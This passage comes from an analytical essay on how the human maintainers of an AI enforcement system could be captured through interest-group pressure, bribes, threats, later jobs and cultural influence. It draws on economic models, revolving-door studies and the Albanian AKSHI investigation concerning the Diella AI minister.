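The enforced parties have the most obvious motive, since they want to pay fewer fines. They can offer maintainers useful information about faults, later jobs and a quieter working life. The danger they pose depends on how many of them there are and how much each has at stake. The Dutch speeding-fine system covers millions of drivers, and an occasional fine costs each of them little. By Olson's reasoning, they would find it as hard to organise as the residents in the clean-air example. A haulage company with 2,000 lorries would be better placed to try to capture the maintainers.

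#### Competitors of the enforced parties

Competitors want strict enforcement against someone else, as the railways did when states limited truck weights. In their introduction to the collection, Lancieri and Zingales cite Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. Complicated rules can also raise rivals' costs. The economics blog Conversable Economist summarises Peltzman's argument that large firms bear the cost of US drug approval far more easily than small innovators, and that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

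A large plant might urge the maintainers to reject any explanation that lacks minute-by-minute logs, knowing that small plants cannot afford to keep them. It could offer the maintainers advice on reading these logs, as well as evidence against its rivals.

Competitors can also make capture harder. If a maintainer exempts one of the ten largest plants, the other nine are at a disadvantage and have the money and knowledge to object. A higher allowance for everyone would not give them that reason to object. Favours to a whole industry are therefore probably safer for a maintainer than favours to one firm, even though they do more damage.

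#### Suppliers of models and computing

A company that supplies the AI model or the computers it runs on sells a complement to enforcement, and Stigler expected industries to seek public support for complements. His example is airlines, which backed federal subsidies for airports. A supplier gains if the agency installs more sensors, sends more cases to the model and finds it expensive to switch to another supplier. It may not care whether plants pay more fines or fewer.

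The supplier could offer maintainers training, free tools and jobs, but it may not need to, because it may already employ some of them, as EDS did in Colorado. A supplier's engineer who chooses test cases that the company's own model handles well is doing what her employer wants. Suppliers can also lobby the government directly, as AI companies do.

Peltzman uses "reverse capture" for industries that regulators create, such as biofuels. AI enforcement could become such an industry. Its firms would exist only because the state requires their product, and they would fight any attempt to do without it.

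#### Ideological movements

Movements want the AI enforcer to apply the rules in ways that serve their cause. They may matter mainly because they help other interests. Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors were closed. Yandle thinks efforts to gain from regulation succeed most often when they are tied to a public concern like the Baptists'.

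In the clean-air case, environmental campaigners and a company that makes chimney filters might both want the allowance cut from 5% to 2%. Campaigners worried about heating bills might join the plants in asking for 12%. Either group of campaigners could give a maintainer a respectable reason to make the change, which the firms could not. An engineer who would refuse a request from a filter company might accept the same request from people whose cause she shares. Her belief in the agency's mission could protect her from an offer of money but leave her open to this kind of appeal.

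Conviction can also distort enforcement, even when no outside interest is involved. In the same collection, the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer argues that many bad policies come from officials' ideology, ignorance or narrow goals.

#### Foreign states

Olson's reasoning applies to a foreign state in an extreme form, because a single government acts alone and has no free riders. Stigler's account of payment does not apply, because a foreign state has no votes to offer. The state might want lenient treatment for plants its companies own, or the production data in the plants' logs. In a crisis, it might want the system to fine or close plants that a rival country depends on. It could offer money or use its intelligence services to threaten people. It might also be willing to spend far more than the $5 million a year that a plant stands to save, since its aims may have nothing to do with profit.

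#### The ruling faction and the security services

A ruling faction might want its opponents' plants fined and its supporters' plants spared. The security services might want access to the sensors and logs, or a hidden way to override the system. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a government body that would collect reports on dangerous capabilities from AI companies, and lists the same kind of abuse, regulatory capture, as one way that body could fail.

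Mehta then describes an "inverse" of capture in which the regulator itself is the threat. It could force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, require backdoors in their systems or punish companies that fall out of political favour. Mehta's evidence is the recent instability of US policy on AI, which shows that a government's goals can move away from safety, but not that any government has used a safety body in this way.

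A faction in power has an advantage over others who might seek to capture the maintainers because it controls the maintainers' budgets, contracts and promotions. It can present what it wants as an instruction and may not have to pay for it. Stigler thought a party without serious rivals would charge industries more for political favours, because competition between parties kept the price down. Such a party might also order the maintainers to do favours for the plants and charge the plants for them.

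#### The maintainers themselves

Maintainers gain from being needed. They might want more staff, a steady flow of repairs and a system that only they understand. Shleifer describes a comparable case, drawing on research by Josh Hurwitz. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43%, but the number of firefighters rose by 54%. Fire crews now race ambulances to medical emergencies, which in Shleifer's view saves few lives, if any. He says officials who did not understand the data introduced the policy, and firefighters' unions now make it impossible to end.

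Stigler would have expected maintainers to seek a licence that kept newcomers out. But he also found that occupations had more trouble getting licences when businesses employed most of their members, because employers have reason to oppose licensing. In his figures for 1960, engineers were only partly licensed. Maintainers could get much the same protection without a law by leaving the code badly documented, which would make them risky to replace.

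If maintainers make themselves irreplaceable purely for their own benefit, that is not capture, but it could make capture easier. Others would struggle to check their work, and an outside interest would have fewer people to persuade.

### When the plants come to depend on the favour

The economist Randall Holcombe argues in a 2022 article, which he summarises in The Beacon's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, that politicians and regulators capture firms, rather than the reverse. He accepts that regulation can benefit firms, but says they come to depend on the benefit and so have to keep supporting the people who can take it away.

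His two main examples are airlines and Disney. When the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, several, including Eastern, Braniff and Pan American, lost their protection and eventually went bankrupt. Some flew on for more than a decade, so deregulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Disney example is more direct. Since 1967 Florida had in effect let Disney run its own local government around Walt Disney World, but the legislature repealed the privilege in 2022 after Disney opposed a law that the governor and legislature supported.

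The ten plants could end up in a similar position. Suppose the allowance has been 12% for five years and the plants have stopped replacing their filters. Going back to 5% would cost them both the yearly saving and the price of new filters. If the filters cost $30 million per plant, each plant would have a strong reason to keep the director or the ruling faction happy, even if the demands made of it grew every year.

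Both of Holcombe's examples involve public privileges, which a government can withdraw openly. But an engineer who threatened to reverse a secret setting might have to explain how it got there. The director could make the threat more safely, since returning it to 5% would look like routine maintenance.

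## Bribes, side payments and threats

The simplest way for a plant to get a lenient setting is to pay a maintainer for it. Economists have studied such deals since the 1980s with a three-level model. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In the clean-air example, the principal is the public, acting through the environment agency, the agents are the plants, and the supervisors are the maintainers.

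The economist Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, uses a factory to explain the problem. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner cannot tie pay to quality directly, so a production engineer checks a sample and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the owner can see every payment that changes hands, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and cutting the worker's pay for each reported fault.

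Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. If each reported fault costs the worker $10, the worker would pay up to $10 to keep a fault out of the report, and an engineer on a fixed wage gains by accepting any such payment. The owner could offer the engineer a reward for each fault, but would have to pay the full $10 to outbid the worker, which is all the owner saves by cutting the worker's pay. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the engineer is useless and the owner would not hire one. The owner does better if they can see another sign of quality, such as the number of pieces customers send back, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it.

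Tirole also expects organisations that face this problem to fall back on impersonal rules and to give supervisors less discretion than their knowledge would justify. An AI enforcer applies this remedy about as fully as possible by taking discretion away from inspectors, but its maintainers still have that discretion.

### When a supervisor stays honest

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) moves the model from the factory to government. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and a monopoly is the agent. The monopoly makes each unit at a cost of *β* − *e*, where *β* depends on its technology and *e* is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. Congress can see the cost but not *β* or *e*.

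Suppose *β*, a firm's cost before its managers make any effort to reduce it, is $100 with poor technology and $95 with good technology. Congress wants a poor-technology firm to bring its cost down to $90, so it pays the managers for $10 of effort. A good-technology firm can pretend its technology is poor, reach $90 with only $5 of effort and collect the same payment. This gain is its stake in keeping the truth from Congress.

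The agency has the time and expertise to investigate which technology the firm has. With probability *p* it learns the truth, and otherwise it learns nothing. It can prove what it learns but cannot invent evidence, so it can lie only by claiming that it found nothing. Congress cannot tell this lie from an honest failure, since an honest agency also finds nothing some of the time (40% of the time if *p* is 0.6).

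The firm knows what the agency found and can pay it to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole also assume, as the factory example does not, that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + *λ*), because side payments lose value in the transfer. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution. Officials would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price, and those who care about public service dislike the deal itself. If several payers have to act together, *λ* also includes the cost of organising them.

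The condition for honesty follows in a few steps. Call the firm's stake *Δ* and the reward for a damaging report *w*. Let *k* = 1/(1 + *λ*) be the share of a payment that survives. The firm will pay at most *Δ* for silence, and to the agency that payment is worth *k* · *Δ*. Silence costs the agency the reward *w*. If *k* · *Δ* is larger than *w*, some payment leaves both of them better off, and they have a deal. The agency therefore reports honestly when

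*w* > *k* · *Δ*

A fixed salary means that *w* is zero, so it gives no protection if any part of a bribe survives.

Laffont and Tirole's main advice is to reduce what a firm gains from a regulator's silence instead of raising the regulator's reward for reporting. In their model, Congress gives the monopoly weaker incentives to cut its costs, so that it gains less from hiding good technology, and accepts some waste in return. In the clean-air case, lower fines would make silence worth less to the plants, but they would also make polluting cheaper.

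They also disagree with the idea, which they trace to Stigler, that the highest bidder wins. In their model, a group has more power if it gains from keeping Congress uninformed, because the agency can sell only its silence. This further disadvantages the residents in the clean-air example, who want someone to expose a bad setting that the plants want kept quiet.

### The price of one maintainer and of five

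Nobody has measured what share of a bribe's value survives to benefit a maintainer, so these figures are invented. Suppose a plant has to send a bribe to an engineer through a shell company and a middleman, who together take 40% of it. The engineer values the money that arrives at a third of its face value, because accepting it could mean losing the job or going to prison. The surviving share is then 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2, so the plant spends $5 for every $1 of benefit to the engineer.

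As in the earlier example, a larger allowance for sensor error saves each of the ten largest plants $5 million a year.

| Whose silence the plants need | Stake for one year | Most the bribe can be worth | Reward that prevents the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One inspector at one plant | $5 million | $1 million | More than $1 million |
| One maintainer who can change the allowance for all ten | $50 million | $10 million | More than $10 million |
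| Five maintainers who must all agree | $50 million | $10 million between them | More than $2 million, for the first to report |

If each plant had its own inspector, the plants could buy this leniency with ten separate bribes worth the same $10 million in total. If each bribe had a 10% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one did would be 65%, against 10% for a single deal with the maintainer. This makes the maintainer safer to bribe than the ten inspectors, as well as harder to outbid.

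Bribery is easier to deter if the agency requires several people to agree to a change. The plants still have only $10 million to hand out among five maintainers, so however they divide it, at least one maintainer gets $2 million or less. A reward of more than $2 million for reporting the bribe gives that person a reason to break the deal. Paying only the first person who reports keeps the reward affordable and gives each of the five a reason to worry that another will report first.

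The reward may have to be larger for two reasons. First, a maintainer who has already changed the setting may be punished for it. If she would pay $3 million to avoid that punishment, the reward has to exceed $5 million, unless the agency promises not to punish the first person who comes forward. Second, a software edit stays in place until somebody reverses it, so the plants may benefit for years. If they expect the larger allowance to last three years, their stake is $150 million, and the reward has to exceed $30 million for a lone maintainer or $6 million for one of the five.

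The agency's spending depends on what it rewards. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress pays whenever the agency proves that the firm's technology is good, so it regularly pays for honest reports even if nobody ever offers a bribe. An environment agency that paid inspectors $1 million for each of 50 violations a year would spend $50 million, which is most of what the clean-air law already costs. A reward for reporting a corrupt offer is due only when someone makes an offer, so it costs almost nothing if it deters the plants. But the maintainer must be able to prove the offer, and a careful plant would put little in writing.

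A plant could also pay a maintainer not to look. An engineer who stops running the night-time tests never learns what the system misses at night and so has nothing to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to such payments and finds that the principal can ignore the danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That is plausible, because an engineer who stops looking also gives up a good chance of earning the reward for reporting a problem. The finding is less reassuring where tests are slow and expensive, or rarely reveal a problem.

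### Where the calculation breaks down

The surviving share is unlikely to stay at 0.2 for every deal. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives the cost of a side deal from the parties' attitudes to risk and finds that it varies with the size of the stake. Laffont and Tirole mention another possibility, in which each of a group's *n* members pays a fixed cost *f* towards collecting the money, so a group with stake *Δ* can deliver *Δ* − *n* · *f*. If it costs $100,000 to bring in each of the ten plants, they spend $1 million of their $50 million stake and can offer the maintainer $49 million. If it costs $5 to reach each of the 20 million residents, collecting the money would cost $100 million, more than the $80 million they stand to lose, and they can offer nothing. A reward of $10 million would stop the plants if the surviving share were 0.2, but would fall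 far short if the costs were fixed per member.

Courts won't enforce a corrupt bargain, so an engineer could take the money and leave the setting unchanged, or a plant could get the setting it wanted and refuse to pay. Laffont and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that side contracts hold. Tirole thinks long relationships sustain such deals in practice, and he sees this as one reason why organisations use outside consultants and why some civil servants move from post to post.

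Software probably makes a corrupt bargain easier to keep, even between strangers. The plants can tell within weeks whether the engineer has changed the allowance, because the fines stop, and the engineer can change it back if the plants stop paying. They could trade leniency for payment one month at a time, without having to trust each other for longer than that.

Repeated dealings also allow open payments. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer to promise a regulator a lucrative later job instead of a hidden bribe. Everyone can see whom the firm hires, so the next regulator has reason to believe that the firm rewards leniency. Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes possible but uncommon, and hopes of a later job more widespread. The surviving share of a legal salary could be far higher than 0.2.

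The calculation fits friendship even less well. A favour between friends may lose none of its value in the transfer, and neither of them has to think of it as a payment. Laffont and Tirole cite a US Defense Department directive that permitted gratuities in a "customary exchange of social amenities between personal friends and relatives". A reward for reporting bribes won't lead an engineer to report a favour she doesn't consider a bribe.

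Tirole's evidence on this point comes from real workplaces. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, who published his studies of a Paris accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly in 1963, found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops because they mostly sided with their employees. The technical engineer likewise protected the privileges of his maintenance workers. Shielding people they worked with every day is quite different from doing favours for an outside firm, but Crozier's supervisors do not seem to have kept quiet for money.

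Threats can have far more effect per dollar than bribes, because the person making a threat does not have to give the engineer anything. Suppose it costs the plants $50,000 to frighten an engineer who would give up $5 million to be safe. Each dollar they spend then has 100 times the effect of a bribe dollar that reaches her in full, and 500 times the effect of a dollar spent on the bribes in the table. Requiring five maintainers to agree also protects less against threats, because a frightened maintainer only has to believe that reporting is dangerous, whereas a bribed one has to end up better off than with the reward. Raising the reward from $2 million to $4 million would still leave it below the $5 million the engineer would give up to be safe.

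Finally, somebody honest has to receive the report. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they admit is clearly an oversimplification, since interest groups also influence its members. If the director of the environment agency has joined the deal, the maintainer would have to collect the reward from one of the people she is accusing.

### Albania's AI minister and the agency that runs it

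Albanian prosecutors' allegations against the managers of a state technology agency include several of these failures. The agency built and runs the AI "minister" that the government presented as a cure for corruption. The allegations concern the agency's purchasing, and nobody has accused its staff of altering the AI system.

The system, called Diella, began on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens use public services. Anliker, a journalist at the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. AKSHI manages the state's digital systems and answers directly to the prime minister, Edi Rama. At first, Diella answered questions and guided people through online services step by step. A few months later it got an avatar, a woman in the traditional costume of northern Albania.

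In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement. Tirana Times reported his claim that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The president's decree appointing the government made Rama himself responsible for Diella.

Almost a year later, Diella's role was still unclear. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the government has promised that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions but has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that there is no public evidence that Diella makes decisions autonomously. It will not be an AI enforcer until it decides whether bids comply with the rules.

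The criminal case became public in December 2025, when Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, carried out a large operation with the National Bureau of Investigation. A special court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. According to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, prosecutors accused eight people. They alleged that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj (Beqiri in some reports), had created a criminal group. Both men escaped arrest at the time.

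Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners of AKSHI contracts in advance, inflated the prices and steered millions of euros to companies connected with the two men. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that officials allegedly received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. If that is true, it illustrates why *k* is less than one, because hidden cash is harder to spend than a salary.

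According to Tirana Times, SPAK alleged in December that the suspects used intimidation, violence and coercion to make competing companies withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 members of the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They also accuse Erion Ismaili, then deputy director for crime investigation at the Tirana police, of belonging to the group and of unlawful competition through violence.

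The three-level model does not include these rival bidders, but a company that loses a rigged tender has its own reasons to complain, so the state gets a second source of information without paying any reward. The alleged threats would have removed that source. They may also have cost little compared with what a contract was worth. Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI* reports that Beqiraj's company, Soft & Solution, earned almost €11 million in profit on about €18 million of income in 2024. Those profits indicate how much the winner of such contracts could lose if a rival's appeal succeeded, though they are not evidence of a crime, since a company with few qualified competitors might earn them honestly.

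The case grew during 2026, although not every ruling went the prosecutors' way:

- In March, NOA's *SPAK vijon hetimet për tenderat e AKSHI-t* (2026) reported that investigators were examining 12 tenders and searching homes that they linked to the suspects. Delibashi left house arrest on 24 March.
- On 20 April a special court ordered the seizure of property, vehicles and bank accounts. The prosecutors' notice, which *Sekuestrimi i pasurive të Agasit, Beqirajt e Karçanajt, SPAK njoftim zyrtar* reprints, values them at more than €40 million and lists bribe-taking by officials among the offences under investigation. An appeals court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for.
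- On 24 July the French authorities arrested Beqiraj after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station.
- On 26 August Albanian police arrested Agasi in the coastal city of Durrës. By then the investigation covered 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).
- In September the special court put the head of the intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, under house arrest and suspended her. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία*, a Greek report, says that prosecutors are investigating whether she helped an offender and disclosed secrets.

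Another allegation from September involves technical staff more directly. *Dosja e SPAK për Ergys Agasin, zbardhen detaje* (2026) reports a claim in the case file that Agasi obtained data from phones that the police's forensic department had unlocked. If this is true, someone with access to that technical work passed the results to a suspect. The report does not establish who did it or what they received in return.

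By mid-October 2026 Karçanaj was no longer under house arrest. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported on 12 October that she had to appear before prosecutors twice a month and that the investigation was continuing. IntelliNews reported in August that prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. Agasi denies the accusations through his lawyer, and the law presumes all of them innocent.

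Even if a court accepts every allegation, the case would provide little evidence about whether anyone can capture the maintainers of an AI enforcer. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and no reporter has published evidence that anyone misused the system. The two AKSHI officials under investigation are managers who awarded contracts and may never have touched a model's instructions or test data. The alleged conduct resembles ordinary corruption in public purchasing, at an agency that happens to run an AI system.

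Still, the people who manage a system's budget and staff can usually get its settings changed. A New York Times report, reposted in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, describes the worry that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, or feed it inaccurate data. One expert quoted there, Dr Hoxhaj, was somewhat reassured that the government had not interfered with the investigation. That matters because independent prosecutors are the closest thing in this case to the honest principal that the theory requires, and there might not have been one inside the agency. If the prosecutors are right, an AKSHI engineer who wanted to report a corrupt offer in 2025 could have met members of the group both in the director's office and at the Tirana police.

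## Hiring, later jobs and shared outlook

Unlike a bribe, a job offer reaches an engineer without losing much of its value or exposing everyone involved to prosecution. The prospect of a job can also influence someone who would never take a bribe, because an engineer who hopes to work for a plant one day may treat it leniently without being asked.

Suppose an engineer earns $110,000 a year at the environment agency and could earn $180,000 at one of the ten largest plants. If going easy on the plants raises her chance of getting such a job by 10 percentage points, and she would keep it for ten years, she gains $70,000 on average by being lenient. With the surviving share of 0.2 from the bribery example, the plants would have to spend $350,000 on bribes to give her the same benefit. If they hire her instead, they pay only her salary and get her work as an engineer in return.

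Those figures are invented, but several studies of patent examiners, credit-rating analysts, lawyers and bank examiners have looked at how real officials respond to such prospects. None of the studies covers people who maintain AI systems, and their results are mixed.

### What the new employer pays for

There are two rival accounts of how the prospect of a later job affects staff. Under the rent-seeking account, they go easy on firms that might hire them. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes the former congressman Barney Frank, who thought it against human nature to criticise a firm and then hope for a job there. Under the human-capital account, staff work harder and enforce more strictly, because skill and toughness make them worth hiring.

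*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) explains that the effect of later job prospects on officials depends on what the employer wants. If a firm wants someone who understands complicated rules, an official who hopes to join it gains by mastering those rules, and perhaps by enforcing them aggressively to show competence. If the firm wants someone who can sway former colleagues, the official gains by making friends and avoiding offence.

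Both kinds of employer could exist in the clean-air case. A plant that wants to know how the AI enforcer reads its logs would look for the engineer who wrote the hardest tests, while a plant that wants a larger allowance for sensor error would look for the engineer who has been most helpful about it.

One person can also behave in both ways. An engineer might build a reputation by being strict with 399 plants while going easy on the one she hopes to join. Her average record would look strict, so a study has to compare how she treats her future employer with how she treats the other plants.

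### Leniency towards future employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, made that comparison at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. They linked just over a million applications, from late 2001 to the end of 2015, to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

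Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. That is 8.5 to 11.9 extra grants per 100 applications, in a sample where 63 out of 100 succeeded. The patents they granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the patents were of lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested several innocent explanations:

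- Some examiners may be generous to everybody, and some law firms may file better applications. The gap remained when they compared each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners.
- Examiners might pick out easy applications from firms they like. But the office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random.
- An examiner might come to admire a firm because it happened to send her good applications, and then apply to work there. This would not explain why examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them.

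The last result matters because examiners cannot know which firms will have vacancies, so those who want to live in Chicago have reason to please several Chicago firms. Examiners who later joined law firms were also more generous to firms near the universities where they had studied, while examiners who stayed at the office were not. The favouritism was strongest in years when private employers were hiring.

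Tabakovic and Wollmann's study is the strongest evidence for the rent-seeking account, but it falls short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for capture because it does not show that the law firms set out to obtain the favourable treatment they received. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that their data do not imply explicit agreements, since tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern.

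Credit-rating agencies show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Their analysts grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and some leave to work for firms they have graded. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that the analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers, but found no inflation in their ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the effect modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

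The economist Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts who rated securitised debt, meaning bundles of loans that banks sell to investors. Analysts who later left for investment banks were on average more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. But they did no better than anyone else on the small fraction of securities that their future employers had underwritten. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, their work on those securities began to deteriorate in their last year at the rating agency Moody's.

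### Toughness as an advertisement

The best evidence for the human-capital account comes from lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 58% were still at the SEC when data collection ended, and 31% had left for private law firms.

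The researchers judged how tough a lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive antagonises influential people who might make it harder for the lawyer to get a later job. The researchers could not judge toughness by whether the SEC won, because 93% of the cases settled.

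SEC lawyers who left for private firms had enforcement results at least as good as those who stayed, and those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been clearly tougher. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on the measure of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely.

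The best lawyers might both win more and get the best offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that, in that case, everyone who left for a good job should have been tougher, but they found this only among lawyers who joined the specialist firms. They also found some signs of rent seeking among the lawyers who joined those firms. Some outcomes were weaker if the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if the new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Employers may value contacts most in these cases.

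Because the SEC does not publish data on people it investigated but never charged, deHaan and colleagues could see only how hard its lawyers fought once a case existed. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, accepted the findings but said his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before any litigation. The missing data is particularly important for maintainers, whose work resembles that earlier stage. An engineer who raises the allowance for sensor error prevents cases from arising, so data on how hard cases are fought would not capture the effect of her decision.

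In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) describe the research on SEC enforcement staff who leave for private practice as inconclusive. Research on bank examiners also lends little support to the rent-seeking account. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, earlier studies that compared states or periods, including one by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), tended not to find capture. Such comparisons can show whether enforcement weakens when more staff are leaving, but they cannot easily show whether an examiner favoured the bank that later hired her.

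Toughness helps enforcement staff get later jobs only if some employer values it. Another ProMarket article reports that the door between the SEC and plaintiffs' law firms, which sue companies on behalf of investors, "does not revolve". Low pay is an unlikely reason, since revenue per lawyer at one leading plaintiffs' firm compares well with that of the leading defence firm. SEC lawyers who want to move to private practice therefore go mainly to defence firms. Maintainers would be in a similar position, because the 20 million residents downwind of the plants don't employ engineers.

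### The job most like a maintainer's

The revolving door seems to work differently from one agency to the next. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts research on the patent office with research on the heads of SEC divisions. The patent office research is consistent with capture, while the SEC research raises the possibility that the revolving door exposes regulators to cultural bias. An average over all these studies would therefore be a poor guide to maintainers, and it makes more sense to look at the staff whose work is most like theirs.

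Patent examiners are the closest match to the staff who maintain AI enforcers. They have technical degrees, and most join straight from university. Each handles a narrow speciality (one unit deals only with the mechanical parts of disk drives) and makes many small decisions that the public never notices. A supervisor must approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Supervisors have their own cases, and the office rewards them for their unit's output. Examiners can submit so many cases at the end of a reporting cycle that nobody has time to read them.

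The agency director who approves the maintainers' updates could receive changes from thirty specialists and may not fully understand them. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, works on a few large cases in open court, where it pays to display skill because opponents may later be employers. A bank examiner is more like an inspector who visits a plant than like the engineer who sets the thresholds.

Every letter from the patent office names the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows which examiner to thank for a favour. The plants, however, would not normally know which of the thirty engineers had written an update. A maintainer would therefore have less reason to do a plant a favour in the hope of a job, unless she also dealt with the plants directly, for example by answering their fault reports.

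But a maintainer can please all ten of the largest plants with one setting, while an examiner has to be generous one application at a time. Examiners were lenient even towards firms that were only potential employers, so an engineer who does not yet know where she will work next might naturally choose a setting that suits the whole industry.

The pay gap probably matters too. With bonuses, patent examiners earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years. A patent agent without a law degree can expect $100,000 or more in most large cities, and a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann name pay as one of the main reasons examiners leave. The gap may well be wider for engineers who can maintain an AI system, because AI companies also want to hire them.

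That last point is a guess, since none of these studies measured the pay or careers of AI staff in public bodies. Testing it would require data on where those people worked before, where they go afterwards, and what they would earn at the companies whose models they configure or test. Patent practitioners have to register with the patent office, which publishes lists of their names and employers, and Tabakovic and Wollmann used those lists to follow examiners into their next jobs. AI engineers have no comparable register, so data on them would be harder to collect.

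If many maintainers do go on to work for AI companies, the favours would go to suppliers rather than plants. An engineer who hoped to join a supplier might choose tests that suit its model while still treating individual plants fairly.

### Complicated systems as something to sell

An official can also raise her market value by making the rules harder to understand. Brezis and Cariolle, in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, describe the "bureaucratic capital" that regulators build up in office and sell after they leave. It consists of connections with former colleagues and inside knowledge of complicated rules, including their loopholes. Red tape adds to this capital because firms will pay someone who can guide them through the rules.

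In their model an official spends *T* years in office and then *τ* years in the industry, where firms pay a price *q* each year for every unit of this capital. Building up the stock *H* takes effort, and institutional constraints make the cost rise more steeply. The parameter *γ* stands for the strength of those constraints. The official chooses *H* to maximise

*τ* · *q* · *H* − *H*^(1+*γ*) / ((1 + *γ*) · *T*^*γ*)

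One more unit brings in *τ* · *q* over the rest of her career and costs (*H*/*T*)^*γ*. Setting the two equal gives

*H* = *T* · (*τ* · *q*)^(1/*γ*)

So an official builds up more of this capital if she expects to spend longer in the industry or if firms pay more for it. Doubling the price doubles the amount she builds up if *γ* is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if *γ* is 2.

Brezis and Cariolle tracked moves between government and the 20 biggest US diversified banks. The top fifth by revenue accounted for about 80% of the moves, and former officials at Goldman Sachs had 698 years of public-sector experience between them. This is good evidence that the largest firms get most of the former officials. The paper's evidence that officials complicate rules on purpose is little more than the recollections of people who had worked with Israel's bank comptrollers.

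A maintainer might not have to add any complexity. An AI enforcer is already hard to understand, and the ten largest plants would pay for an engineer's knowledge of which explanations it tends to accept. The model adds a reason for her to leave the enforcer hard to understand, since clear documentation would give every plant free access to knowledge she could otherwise sell.

### Influence through identity, status and relationships

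Outsiders can also influence staff who have no interest in another job. James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, calls this cultural capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describes three mechanisms by which regulators come to adopt an industry's positions:

1. **Identity.** Regulators are more likely to accept positions from people they see as members of their own group.
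2. **Status.** They are more likely to accept positions from people they see as having higher standing, whether social, economic or intellectual.
3. **Relationships.** They are more likely to accept positions from people in their social networks.

Each mechanism can work alone. For example, a civil servant may distrust bankers as a group but still hesitate to upset one whose children go to school with hers.

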